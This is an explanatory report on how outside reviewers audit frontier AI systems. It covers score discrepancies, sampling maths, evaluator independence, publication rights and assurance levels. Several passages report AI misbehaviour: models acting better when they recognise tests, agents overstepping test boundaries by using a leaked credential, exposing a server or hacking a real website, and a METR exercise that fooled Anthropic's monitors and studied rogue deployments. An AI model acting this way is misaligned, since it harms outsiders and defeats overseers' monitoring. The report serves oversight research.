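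Researchers have started to study how much access, data and compute an audit needs. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) describes three case studies in which an auditor trains a neural network to do the audit, for example to detect whether a reply is a lie. The study varies how many of the target model's layers the auditor can see, how many queries the auditor can make, and how large the auditor's network is. An audit report that gives only the type of access omits the number of queries and the size of the auditor's network.

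### Two scores for o3

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* also claims that black-box results are guaranteed to reflect how a system would behave in practice. That can be true only if auditors run the same system that is used in practice, in the same way, and outside auditors often can't be sure they have done so.

In December 2024 OpenAI claimed that its o3 model scored 25% on FrontierMath. *OpenAI’s o3* (Crouse, 2025) reports that Epoch AI ran the test after the model's release in April 2025 and got about 10%. Epoch AI said OpenAI's figure may have come from an earlier set of 180 problems, while its own came from 290. With sets of those sizes, the 15-point difference has a 95% margin of error of only about 7 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

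Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used a stronger scaffold, more computation per answer or a different set of problems. The different problems can't explain the whole gap if the 290 include the earlier 180. A score of 10% on 290 problems is 29 correct answers, and even if all 29 were among the earlier 180, the released model would have scored only 16% on that set.

Another, simpler explanation was that OpenAI had released a different model. ARC Prize, which had tested o3 before its release, said that the public version had been tuned for chat and product use and that every released version used less computation than the one it had tested. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* quotes this statement and a similar one from OpenAI's Wenda Zhou, who said the production model was optimised more for speed and real-world use. The released model also did significantly worse than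 the preview when ARC Prize tested it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured*.

OpenAI's involvement in the test further complicates the comparison. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the questions and had the solutions to all but 50. A model could therefore have seen the answers, and one way to check would be to compare its scores on those 50 questions with its scores on the rest. Both o3 figures also predate June 2026, when Epoch AI addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

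Both scores could be correct. Epoch AI's score is the better guide to what customers could get from o3. But running the public version can't show what OpenAI's best version was able to do in December 2024. To learn that, a reviewer would need OpenAI's records of the model version, scaffold and computation.

Outsiders' runs can also fail for practical reasons. When Epoch AI tested Grok 4 on 48 FrontierMath problems, network errors and timeouts affected eight of them, and these generally counted as wrong. The model solved one problem, for a score of 2%. If it had also solved all eight affected problems, it would have scored 19%.

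The reviewer may also have little time. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biology skills, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to test Astra before release but received four. According to a standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20, NPR reports in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*.

Reading published scores has a similar weakness if the reader doesn't know which version is current. When OpenAI launched Astra on 3 September 2026, its announcement first gave one score for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 as 87.8%. The figure was 78% less than three hours later and 83% the next day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026). A reviewer who quotes such a score should keep a dated copy.

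### When the model recognises the test

Even running the right model can mislead a reviewer if the model behaves better because it recognises a test. Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher quoted by NPR, believes models are becoming so aware of their situation that people are losing the ability to evaluate them when the models think nobody is watching.

A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model recognises a share r of the tests and never misbehaves in those. In the rest it misbehaves at the same rate p as in real use. Then

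observed rate = (1 − r) · p

A model might behave well whenever it recognises a test, and otherwise behave as it would in real use. In that case, if it recognises 80% of the tests and evaluators observe misbehaviour in 1% of all tests, the rate in real use is 5%. If it recognises every test, evaluators would observe no misbehaviour however often the model misbehaves in real use, and running more tests of the same kind would not help.

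Reviewers rarely know r. They can count how often a model mentions a test in its chain of thought, but it may recognise a test without mentioning it, as METR thought Opus 4 might. Recognising a test also doesn't prove that the model changed its behaviour. To measure that, evaluators have to run the same task with and without the clues that it is a test, and keep everything else the same.

Records of real use avoid the problem of a model recognising a test, because no one staged the interactions. They are better evidence than tests of how a released model treats ordinary users. But they don't exist for a new model, they cover only what people happened to ask, and they usually show the model with its safeguards on. Even in ordinary use, a model may suspect that someone is monitoring it.

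Replays of real use, such as OpenAI's deployment simulation, can help evaluate a new model because evaluators don't have to invent the requests. But the tools and surroundings are still simulated, and the model could recognize the replay from any difference from the live environment. For dangerous actions too rare to appear in records or replays, artificial tests may be the only option.

Some tests remain useful even when the model recognizes them. A model that completes a dangerous task, for example, has shown that it can. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that there is fairly strong evidence that current models don't game their tasks in pursuit of very long-term goals. But he thinks it is very difficult to make results informative about settings that evaluators haven't tested.

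### Tests that affected outsiders

Testing an AI system's hacking skills can damage computers, as the attack on Hugging Face showed, whereas reading transcripts can't. OpenAI (2026) described two other incidents from the summer of 2026, both during tests by outside organisations.

The first was at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), where agents had to break into a simulated network. AISI had given them internet access to download tools and had turned off safeguards that would have hidden their full ability. It told them which simulated systems they could attack, but not what they could do on the open internet. AISI identified 19 events in which agents went beyond the test's boundary. GPT-5.6 Sol was responsible for two, and models from another developer for the rest. In one of its two events, GPT-5.6 Sol used an access credential that another agent had left in public view, and in the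 other it exposed a server from the test environment to the internet. Neither action was necessary for the task. The test started on 25 July, and AISI detected the activity on 28 July and contained it within about an hour.

In the second incident, Irregular, a security testing company, told the models that they had no internet access but had left them connected through a configuration error. A fictional target happened to have the same name as a real website, and a model broke into the real site. The model apparently thought the site was part of the simulation, so an instruction to attack only simulated systems might not have stopped it.

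Running a test with internet access and reduced safeguards gives better evidence of what an attacker could achieve, but it also makes accidents more harmful. Before asking for such a run, a reviewer should find out whether existing records already answer the question. If they don't, the evaluator needs a written boundary, checks that the isolation works, live monitoring and a rule for when to stop. OpenAI said it would review how it handles these matters with outside testers.

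### Combining both in the Frontier Risk Report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, covering 16 February to 16 March 2026, combined reviewing existing evidence with running the systems, on a larger scale. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chain of thought, and to non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR asked whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It divided the question into means, motive and opportunity, and its *Progress Report* (2026) lists the evidence for each.

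| Question | Evidence from records and company answers | Evidence from running something |
|---|---|---|
| Means: what could the agents do? | How companies use agents internally; public reports of performance | Six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenge tasks |
| Motive: might they attempt harm? | Incidents from published and private reports; the incentives in training | Cheating in METR's own tests |
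| Opportunity: could an attempt succeed? | Model architecture; monitoring arrangements; statements about how companies trained the reasoning | Tests with reasoning turned off; experiments on misleading reasoning; an attempt to evade Anthropic's monitors |

METR needed evidence from both columns to assess whether monitors could catch an agent by reading its reasoning. Information about the models' architecture showed that they couldn't reason at length without writing it down, and the tests showed how well they did without written reasoning. METR still had to rely on the companies' statements that they had not intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible.

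In its attempt to evade Anthropic's monitors, METR operated the safeguards but not the model. A METR researcher spent weeks inside the company playing the part of a misbehaving AI, and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the researcher planned this in notes that the monitors didn't see, and METR judged that Anthropic would have caught the researcher almost immediately if it had monitored those notes as it would a model's reasoning. METR could not have learned what it did about the safeguards by running a model that chose to behave well.

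METR concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust. It said its broad access let it state this limit without the caveats of its earlier projects. Because the limit is an upper bound on the agents' abilities, it depends on whether their weaker results on tasks that required stealth and strategic judgement reflected their real abilities. METR gave little weight to standard tests of whether models are inclined to misbehave, or to artificial demonstrations of misalignment.

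METR let companies withdraw silently before approving the use of their non-public information, so readers know that four companies completed the process but not whether any others started it.

### Re-running a random sample

Few reviewers can get that much access. A cheaper way to combine the two is to read all the records and re-run a few of the tests, chosen at random. Suppose that 10% of a developer's results are wrong and the reviewer re-runs 20. The chance of including at least one wrong result is

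1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

or about 88%. The table gives the chance for other cases.

| Share of results that are wrong | 20 re-runs | 50 re-runs | 100 re-runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18% | 39% | 63% |
| 5% | 64% | 92% | 99% |
| 10% | 88% | 99% | Over 99.9% |

Re-running a small sample of results is a good way to catch widespread errors, but it can easily miss rare ones. If all 20 re-runs match the original results, as many as 14% of the results could still be wrong, at the usual 95% confidence level.

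These figures assume that a re-run always exposes a wrong result. If it does so only half the time, the chance of catching a problem in the example falls from 88% to 64%. A model that solves a task 70% of the time will also fail 30% of re-runs even when the original success was genuine, so one mismatch isn't evidence of fraud. The reviewer has to repeat the doubtful tasks several times and compare the success rates.

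The reviewer should draw the sample after the developer has handed over its results, so that nobody can take special care with the sampled tasks. It also makes sense to add the few results that the developer's conclusion depends on most, and to report these separately because they were not chosen at random.

Sampling can also reduce the number of runs a new evaluation needs. Epoch AI had so many connection errors with DeepSeek-V3.2 that it picked 100 FrontierMath problems at random and retried each one until it finished. With 100 problems instead of 290, the margin of error is about 1.7 times as large, but connection errors don't count as wrong answers.

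Another compromise is for the developer to run the model and an outsider to grade the answers. OpenAI ran ChatGPT Agent on FrontierMath 16 times, and Epoch AI graded the answers. The outsider doesn't have to trust the developer's grading, but still has to trust the developer's account of which model it ran and how many times.

None of these designs fixes weak elicitation, because a re-run with the same scaffold will probably reproduce a score that is too low.

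### Choosing between reading, sampling and testing

Whether the reviewer has to run the system depends mainly on which of the seven kinds of claim they have to judge. The reviewer can ask someone else to do any new runs, but then has to check the new records as carefully as the old ones.

| Claim | Reading | Re-running a sample | Full testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The behaviour occurred, or the ability is at least this great | Enough if the transcript and outcome are genuine | Useful if someone could have altered the record | Not needed |
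| The evaluator ran the test as described | Enough if the logs and settings are complete | Useful if the logs leave out important settings | Not needed |
| The evaluator computed the score correctly | Enough if the raw outputs are available | Needed only for tasks that were themselves faulty | Needed only if most tasks were faulty |
| The behaviour has this frequency in the recorded runs | Enough if the labels are accurate and no runs are missing | Useful if the records may be false | Not needed |
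| The system cannot do it | Can refute the claim, but rarely supports it alone | Checks the old result, not the elicitation | Needed, with elicitation at least as strong as the claim assumes |
| It would not do it under other conditions | Enough if the logs cover those conditions and behaviour is stable | Replaying a sample of real use can test a new model | Needed for conditions that no record or replay covers |
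| A given part of training caused it | Enough if the developer has already compared models trained with and without it | Testing saved checkpoints can rule out some causes | Needed if no such comparison exists: train both versions and test them |

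## Independence of the reviewer and of the evidence

An outsider who re-runs a developer's tests usually needs the developer to supply the model, explain the settings and allow publication, while one who only reads the existing evidence needs the developer to supply the records. Either may claim to be independent, but this can mean independent of the developer's money and management, of its decisions about access, of its control over publication, or of its evidence. Independence in one of these respects doesn't guarantee independence in the others.

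METR accepts no payment for assessing risks, although AI companies give it free tokens and access to models. The table compares its review of OpenAI's gpt-oss experiments with its test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Independence in | Review of the gpt-oss experiments | Test of GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Money and organisation | Separate nonprofit, no payment | Separate nonprofit, no payment |
| Access | OpenAI supplied the material and limited the scope | OpenAI supplied two versions of the model and a guide to setting up the scaffold |
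| Publication | OpenAI had to approve the post | OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post |
| Evidence | OpenAI's own experiments | METR's own runs, plus OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire |

METR (2025) disclosed OpenAI's right of approval at the top of the gpt-oss review, and did the same for GPT-5.6 Sol. METR ran the model and so obtained evidence that OpenAI had not produced, but it still relied on OpenAI to say which version it was testing.

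A tester can also lose access to the final version of a system. OpenAI said outside testers working for it had confirmed that the final safeguards on GPT-5.5 blocked every verified serious attempt to bypass them in cybersecurity. The UK's AISI could not properly test that final configuration, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). AISI therefore had no evidence of its own about whether the final safeguards worked, even though OpenAI neither owns nor governs it.

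### Two readers and one set of records

Suppose a developer's records mislead with probability 10%, and anyone who relies on misleading records reaches the wrong conclusion. When the records are sound, each reader still errs with probability 10%, separately from the other. If two readers share the records, the chance that both are wrong is

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.109

or 10.9%. If each has separate records of the same quality, each reader is wrong with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, and the chance that both are wrong is

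0.19² ≈ 0.036

or 3.6%. With shared records, even a hundred readers can't bring the chance that everyone is wrong below 10%. With separate records, three readers would all be wrong only 0.7% of the time.

For a yes-or-no question, such as whether a model has crossed a threshold, a more useful measure is how often two readers are wrong when they agree. The table adds a case in between, where the readers have different records but half of the risk has a common cause, such as the developer giving both of them the same wrong account of which model it tested.

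| Records | Both readers wrong | Wrong, given that they agree |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 10.9% | 13.0% |
| Different, with half of the risk from a common cause | 7.1% | 9.3% |
| Fully separate | 3.6% | 5.2% |

A single reader is wrong 19% of the time, so a second reader of the same records is worth having. But most of the remaining error comes from the records, and a more careful reader can't remove it.

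Anthropic supplied all the non-public evidence for METR's review of Anthropic's pilot sabotage report, including a critique by the company's own Alignment Stress-Testing Team (METR, 2025). If that team and METR both found a claim convincing after reading the same material, their agreement should count for less than agreement between reviewers with separate evidence. METR's time horizon measurements helped because METR had made them itself.

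Reviewers can find separate records without running new tests. Hugging Face's own record of when it cut the agents off matches OpenAI's transcripts. That match is better evidence of the timing than agreement among three investigators who had all read the transcripts.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

In the Indian state of Gujarat, certain industrial plants must hire a private auditor to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. The plant normally chooses and pays the auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement in a two-year experiment with 473 plants. They picked about half of the plants at random, assigned them auditors at random, and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. A second team re-measured a random sample of the auditors'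 readings. In the second year, auditors could also earn more for accuracy.

The remaining plants kept the usual system, under which many auditors reported readings just below the legal limit. Auditors in this group reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter (dust and soot), but re-measurement showed that 59% did. Auditors under the new arrangement were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit. The plants they audited also cut pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants.

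AI developers, like the Gujarat plants, mostly choose their own reviewers. OpenAI offers to pay all of its outside assessors, in money or in credits for using its models, and says payment never depends on the results. That rule is sensible, but reviewers still face pressure to report favorably, because a developer that dislikes an honest report can hire someone else next time, as the plants could.

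Random assignment would be difficult to copy. The Frontier Model Forum noted in 2025 that few organisations could carry out rigorous and secure assessments of advanced models. These organisations also have different skills, so a developer that needs a biology test can't accept an assessor chosen at random. Central payment is easier to copy, since it only requires someone other than the developer to pay.

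Re-measurement would work best for claims that a second team can check in the same way as the first, such as a benchmark score or a count of incidents. The second team could re-run a random sample of the tests, though it would need access to the model. But nobody has an instrument that measures whether a model has hidden goals, so a second team looking for them might only repeat the first team's mistake.

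The Gujarat researchers changed several things at once, so their comparison of plants can't show how much each change contributed. If re-measurement caused most of the improvement, an AI evaluator with central funding but no separate evidence might not be much more reliable than before. The fall in pollution may be harder to reproduce than the improvement in honesty. The plants had to answer to a regulator that would see the truthful readings, whereas an AI evaluator's report often goes to a developer that invited the evaluator and is free to decide how to respond.

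### The right to publish

METR had no right to tell anyone outside the companies what it found in its early work on GPT-4 and Claude. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes these projects as informal pilots or research collaborations under nondisclosure agreements, and asks people not to say that METR audited either model.

By November 2025, OpenAI supported publication by outside evaluators but kept control over it. The contract excerpts OpenAI released let an evaluator use its work for research or academic publication if the use was non-commercial, disclosed no confidential information and had OpenAI's prior written approval. Confidential information included outputs of unreleased models, the evaluator's own work product and the terms of the agreement. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy.

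A developer's right to approve reviews can distort what readers see even if the developer never changes a word. Suppose one review in five is unfavourable, and the developer approves every favourable review but blocks half of the unfavourable ones. Only one published review in nine will then be unfavourable. These numbers are invented, but outsiders would have trouble discovering the real ones when the agreements are confidential.

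A right to redact is less restrictive, especially if the reviewer can say where the redactions are and whether they matter. METR's Frontier Risk Report came closer to this. The companies had to approve METR's use of their non-public information, but METR wrote the report and says it had more editorial independence than in earlier projects.

CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes a pilot at OpenAI in July and August 2026 that had stricter terms. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher, who worked under escort on OpenAI's devices. They could publish only a broad summary of their 61-page report and could not independently disclose redactions.

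Developers have a legitimate reason for some of these controls. They worry that people who work inside several companies could carry trade secrets from one to another, or that someone could steal them from the evaluator. METR's list of posts includes an August 2026 notice of two security incidents. In one, attackers stole an access key for public models, and in the other, they probed METR's public systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. But a developer can protect its secrets by redacting specific facts, without a veto over the conclusions.

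### Anthropic's three tiers

In October 2026 Anthropic announced that METR would work inside the company as an evaluator. Earlier the same week, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access.

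| Tier | Access | Publication | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator can challenge publicly | None named |
| Third | Close to an employee's | Similar to the second tier | METR |

SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and greater publication rights afterwards.

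Six METR employees have Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's risk assessment teams. Anthropic says it can't veto METR's findings about its risks, incidents or practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can question them in public without revealing what they cover. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

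CNA and UA.News differ on what METR can't see. CNA reports that METR can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. UA.News says Anthropic may remove the same three categories from publications, which would leave open whether METR can read them.

The difference matters most for architecture. METR's Frontier Risk Report used information about model architecture to judge whether models could reason at length without writing anything down. METR can check such a claim and report the result if it can read about the architecture, even if it can't publish the details. Without that access, it has to accept Anthropic's description.

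Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station permanent inspectors at the largest banks. METR does have similar daily access, but it works at Anthropic because Anthropic agreed to it, whereas a bank can't choose its regulator or dismiss the inspectors.

### Ties of money and business

Anthropic had chosen a very different organisation in September, when it announced that the large consulting company Accenture would supply embedded evaluators through its AI business, Faculty. Each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in the effort over five years, and Anthropic would fund Accenture's work directly, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

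On the same day, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter on what would make embedded evaluators independent. They wanted evaluators that AI companies do not own or govern, that have no other significant business with those companies, and that accept no payment or reward that depends on their findings.

The letter's minimum conditions don't rule out direct funding, provided the amount doesn't depend on the findings. The condition about other business is harder for Accenture to meet. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Anthropic said it chose Accenture partly because the company helps businesses and governments deploy AI. That work may well help Accenture design realistic tests, but it also gives the company an interest in its clients buying AI systems, including the ones it evaluates.

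Anthropic defended the direct funding by saying the work was important and urgent, and said that in the long term money should come from pooled or government sources. It also said Accenture would not be its only evaluator and would work with other developers too. More evaluators would make Anthropic less dependent on Accenture's judgement, but wouldn't reduce Accenture's business ties.

Critics including David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, have also questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replied that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million over six months, so it may be better able than a small contractor to give up a relationship with a developer. But its reply about funding doesn't address the personal ties. Such ties are probably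 hard to avoid in a field with so few qualified evaluators, and the practical remedy is to disclose them and keep people off reviews where they have a direct stake.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its own embedded assessments on 16 November 2026. It chose METR, Apollo Research (which studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems), Transluce (which builds tools for examining such systems) and Goodfire (which specialises in interpretability). The table draws on the statements by OpenAI and the assessors that thezvi quotes and summarises.

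| Assessor | Task | Access and time | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, with selected models, checkpoints, training data and staff | Two reports, subject to redactions |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | No terms announced |
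| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests after training | Six weeks, with selected models, test results and staff | No public results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging training with interpretability tools | Researchers working inside OpenAI | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

METR can set its own priorities within the selected run and carry out its own elicitation experiments. OpenAI and METR have agreed in principle on a broader assessment of OpenAI's monitors but have not settled its scope. Transluce expects to return for about eight weeks in early 2027 to study, among other things, how test results affect release decisions.

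As thezvi points out, Goodfire's role is closer to consulting than to review, because its main audience is the team whose work it examines. This doesn't make its work less useful, but the work doesn't count as a fourth independent opinion on whether OpenAI's models are safe.

Apollo will assess whether training gave models an incentive to subvert control, whether strong tests elicit subversion, whether any model has attempted it during internal use, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. It can read code, training data and reward records, and query intermediate checkpoints. However, UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI has restricted the work to agreed claims, models and periods. The restriction on periods matters a lot for the claim about internal use, because Apollo can't count attempts in months whose logs it doesn't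 see.

OpenAI may withhold information because of security risks, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but it has agreed not to do so simply because the information is unfavourable. It can also limit how much of the supporting evidence Apollo publishes, which could make it hard for others to check how Apollo reached its conclusions (Infobae, *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan*, 2026). Apollo can, however, explain how redactions affect its conclusions.

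### When an employee's account needs the company's approval

Apollo can publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

This rule is reasonable in that an employee may misremember or know only part of the story, and a formal statement makes the company answerable for what it says. But the rule works badly when an employee contradicts the company, which is when interviews are most valuable. Unless Apollo finds support elsewhere, it can publish the employee's account only if OpenAI confirms it, and the account then becomes another statement from the developer.

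Apollo's right to report a refusal is an important safeguard. Suppose an employee says that a team switched off a monitor for a week, the logs for that week are outside the agreed period, and OpenAI won't attest to what happened. Apollo can't publish the allegation, but it can tell readers that it couldn't reach a conclusion about monitoring because OpenAI declined an attestation, so they would at least know to be careful with that part of the report.

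OpenAI also decides which employees Apollo can speak to, although Apollo can suggest names. If someone OpenAI hasn't chosen approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee would therefore find it hard to raise a concern privately through Apollo.

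### The dispute over Altman's pledge

In September, after Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman said his company would do the same and give them "employee-like access". Many AI safety researchers said the November agreements fell far short of this. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow scopes, that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages.

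Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of an assessor's team, and that it gives different assessors very different terms. Mother Jones disclosed that its parent organisation has sued OpenAI. The article compares the agreements with METR's October proposal that evaluators should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that its assessment with METR was narrower than that proposal.

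OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak with employees who aren't on the approved list and have a way to get company statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI also linked the programme to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement it signed in September.

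OpenAI may be right that embedded work has no standard of its own, but evaluators had already begun to write rules for outside evaluations in general. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) says its staff contributed to AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard on the independence, access and transparency of third-party evaluations. OpenAI also doesn't need an industry standard to let assessors read Slack or speak privately with staff, and Anthropic gave METR broader access a month earlier.

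The agreements give outsiders substantial evidence they couldn't otherwise get. METR can run its own experiments on checkpoints from OpenAI's largest training run, and Apollo can examine reward records. But none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which thezvi considers the main job of an embedded evaluator.

Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed also regard the agreements as a retreat from Altman's pledge. They had worked closely on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and they argue that the structure makes it easy for OpenAI to hide things. One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that during his last week at the company he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why the auditors had to negotiate when Altman had already committed publicly, and said nobody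 had a good answer.

OpenAI apparently dismissed three employees on the grounds that they had shared information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration. Outsiders can't judge whether the dismissals were justified, but thezvi argues that they could have a chilling effect either way. This seems plausible, since employees whom OpenAI approves to speak with assessors may say less if they are unsure what they can safely share.

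## Stating what the review supports

Apollo can tell readers how a refusal by OpenAI limits its conclusions, but nobody has settled how AI assessors should word such limits. Accountants have had rules for this for decades. These rules sort evidence by how the auditor obtained it and require an auditor who has done less work to write a weaker conclusion.

### Matching the words to the work

ISA 500, the international standard on audit evidence, describes the main ways to obtain evidence. The table lists five of them, each with an equivalent for AI systems.

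| Kind of evidence | In a financial audit | In a review of an AI system | Does anyone run the system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Reading contracts and invoices | Reading transcripts, settings and training records | No |
| Inquiry | Questioning staff | Sending an assurance checklist or interviewing employees | No |
| Observation | Watching staff count stock | Watching the developer carry out a test | Yes, the developer |
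| Recalculation | Adding up the figures again | Recomputing a score from the raw outputs | No |
| Reperformance | Carrying out one of the company's procedures again | Grading the answers again, or re-running the test | Only for a re-run |

A reviewer can use most of these methods without operating anything. But ISA 500 says that inquiry alone is usually not enough, so a reviewer who has only the developer's answers needs other evidence to compare them with. Observation covers only the time the auditor is watching, when people may follow a procedure more carefully. Evaluation awareness creates the same problem with models, which may behave differently when they recognize that they are being tested.

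For subjects other than past financial statements, such as whether a company has obeyed a law, auditors can use IAASB's *International Standard on Assurance Engagements (ISAE) 3000 (Revised)*. (The IAASB is the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board.) It distinguishes two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the auditor gathers enough evidence to make the risk of a wrong conclusion acceptably low, then gives an opinion. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work, accepts a higher risk, and reports only whether anything suggested a problem. Adapted to a developer's test report, the two conclusions would read roughly like this:

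- Reasonable assurance: "In our opinion, the developer ran its tests, in all material respects, as its report describes."
- Limited assurance: "Based on the work we did and the evidence we obtained, nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that the developer did not run its tests, in all material respects, as its report describes."

An auditor who had barely looked could truthfully write a limited assurance conclusion, which says that nothing has come to their attention to suggest a material misstatement. ISAE 3000 therefore requires even limited assurance to be meaningful, and the auditor has to summarise the work so that readers can judge how much to rely on the conclusion. Neither limited nor reasonable assurance corresponds to a fixed probability that the conclusion is right.

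The auditor also needs suitable criteria to measure the subject against, and readers must have access to those criteria. A reviewer could give assurance that a developer followed its written test plan, but not that the model is safe, because there are no agreed criteria for that claim. OpenAI's thresholds for gpt-oss would not have met the second requirement, since even METR never saw them.

### Four levels for AI audits

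*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) adapts assurance levels to companies that build the most capable models. At each higher level, the auditor gets more access and takes less on trust.

| AI Assurance Level (AAL) | Access | Duration | What the auditor takes on trust | What the auditor could say |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Queries to several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents; written statements | A few weeks to a few months | Most of what the company says | Three weeks of testing produced no evidence of a certain dangerous ability |
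| AAL-2, moderate | Some access to models' internals; samples of logs; safety cases, incident records and staff interviews | Months | That the samples are typical and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | Repeating the company's tests gave the same results, and it followed its release rule for this model |
| AAL-3, high | Full access to models and training data; continuous monitoring; authority to examine anything | Several years | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | The company has made no undisclosed training run above an agreed size |
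| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident logs throughout; hardware checks; unannounced inspections; several independent teams | Continuous | Very little, since the auditor allows for determined cheating | The company has kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to evade them |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They estimate, very loosely, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. They thought both might become possible in 2027 if significant investment began soon.

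The higher assurance levels also cover more of the company. An auditor can be right about one system and still mislead readers about the company's overall risk, which Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error. For example, the auditor may test the public chatbot and miss an internal model with wider permissions. The developer may relax a filter after the test, or combine parts that are safe separately but not together. It may secure its public product well but leave the model's weights easy to steal. An AAL-1 audit can rule out few of these errors, so its conclusion applies to one system, and readers can infer little from it about the company as a whole.

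The scale has no level for a read-only review, because even AAL-1 includes tests by the auditor. The investigators of the Hugging Face incident had extensive transcripts and spoke with OpenAI's researchers, but they couldn't query the main model. Rating their review AAL-1 would imply tests they never ran, and it wouldn't show how much they had read. A report could avoid this by stating separately how much access the reviewer had to the records and to the model.

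The levels also describe the work that goes into an audit, and nobody has measured how often auditors at each level are wrong. Brundage and colleagues describe an AAL-3 conclusion as highly likely to be true but give no error rate. They suggest checking whether different auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. This check would reveal careless judgement but not errors in the evidence. Planting known faults and counting how many the auditors find would be a better test.

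Brundage and colleagues sometimes promise too much. In their summary, they claim that auditors at AAL-4 can rule out materially significant deception, but in the detailed description they concede that a completely new method of evasion could succeed. The name "limited assurance" for AAL-1 could also mislead people who know ISAE 3000, since Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that such work would not qualify as an audit under some standards in other fields. Several of them work for organisations that assess AI systems, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, and so have an interest in demand for audits.

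Their list of what an audit report should contain is useful even to someone who rejects their assurance levels. It includes the scope, anything the auditor excluded and why, the assurance level, the conclusions with any reservations, and the reasoning. If a company refuses access without adequate justification, they want auditors to draw "adverse inferences", citing ISA 705, the auditing standard on modified opinions.

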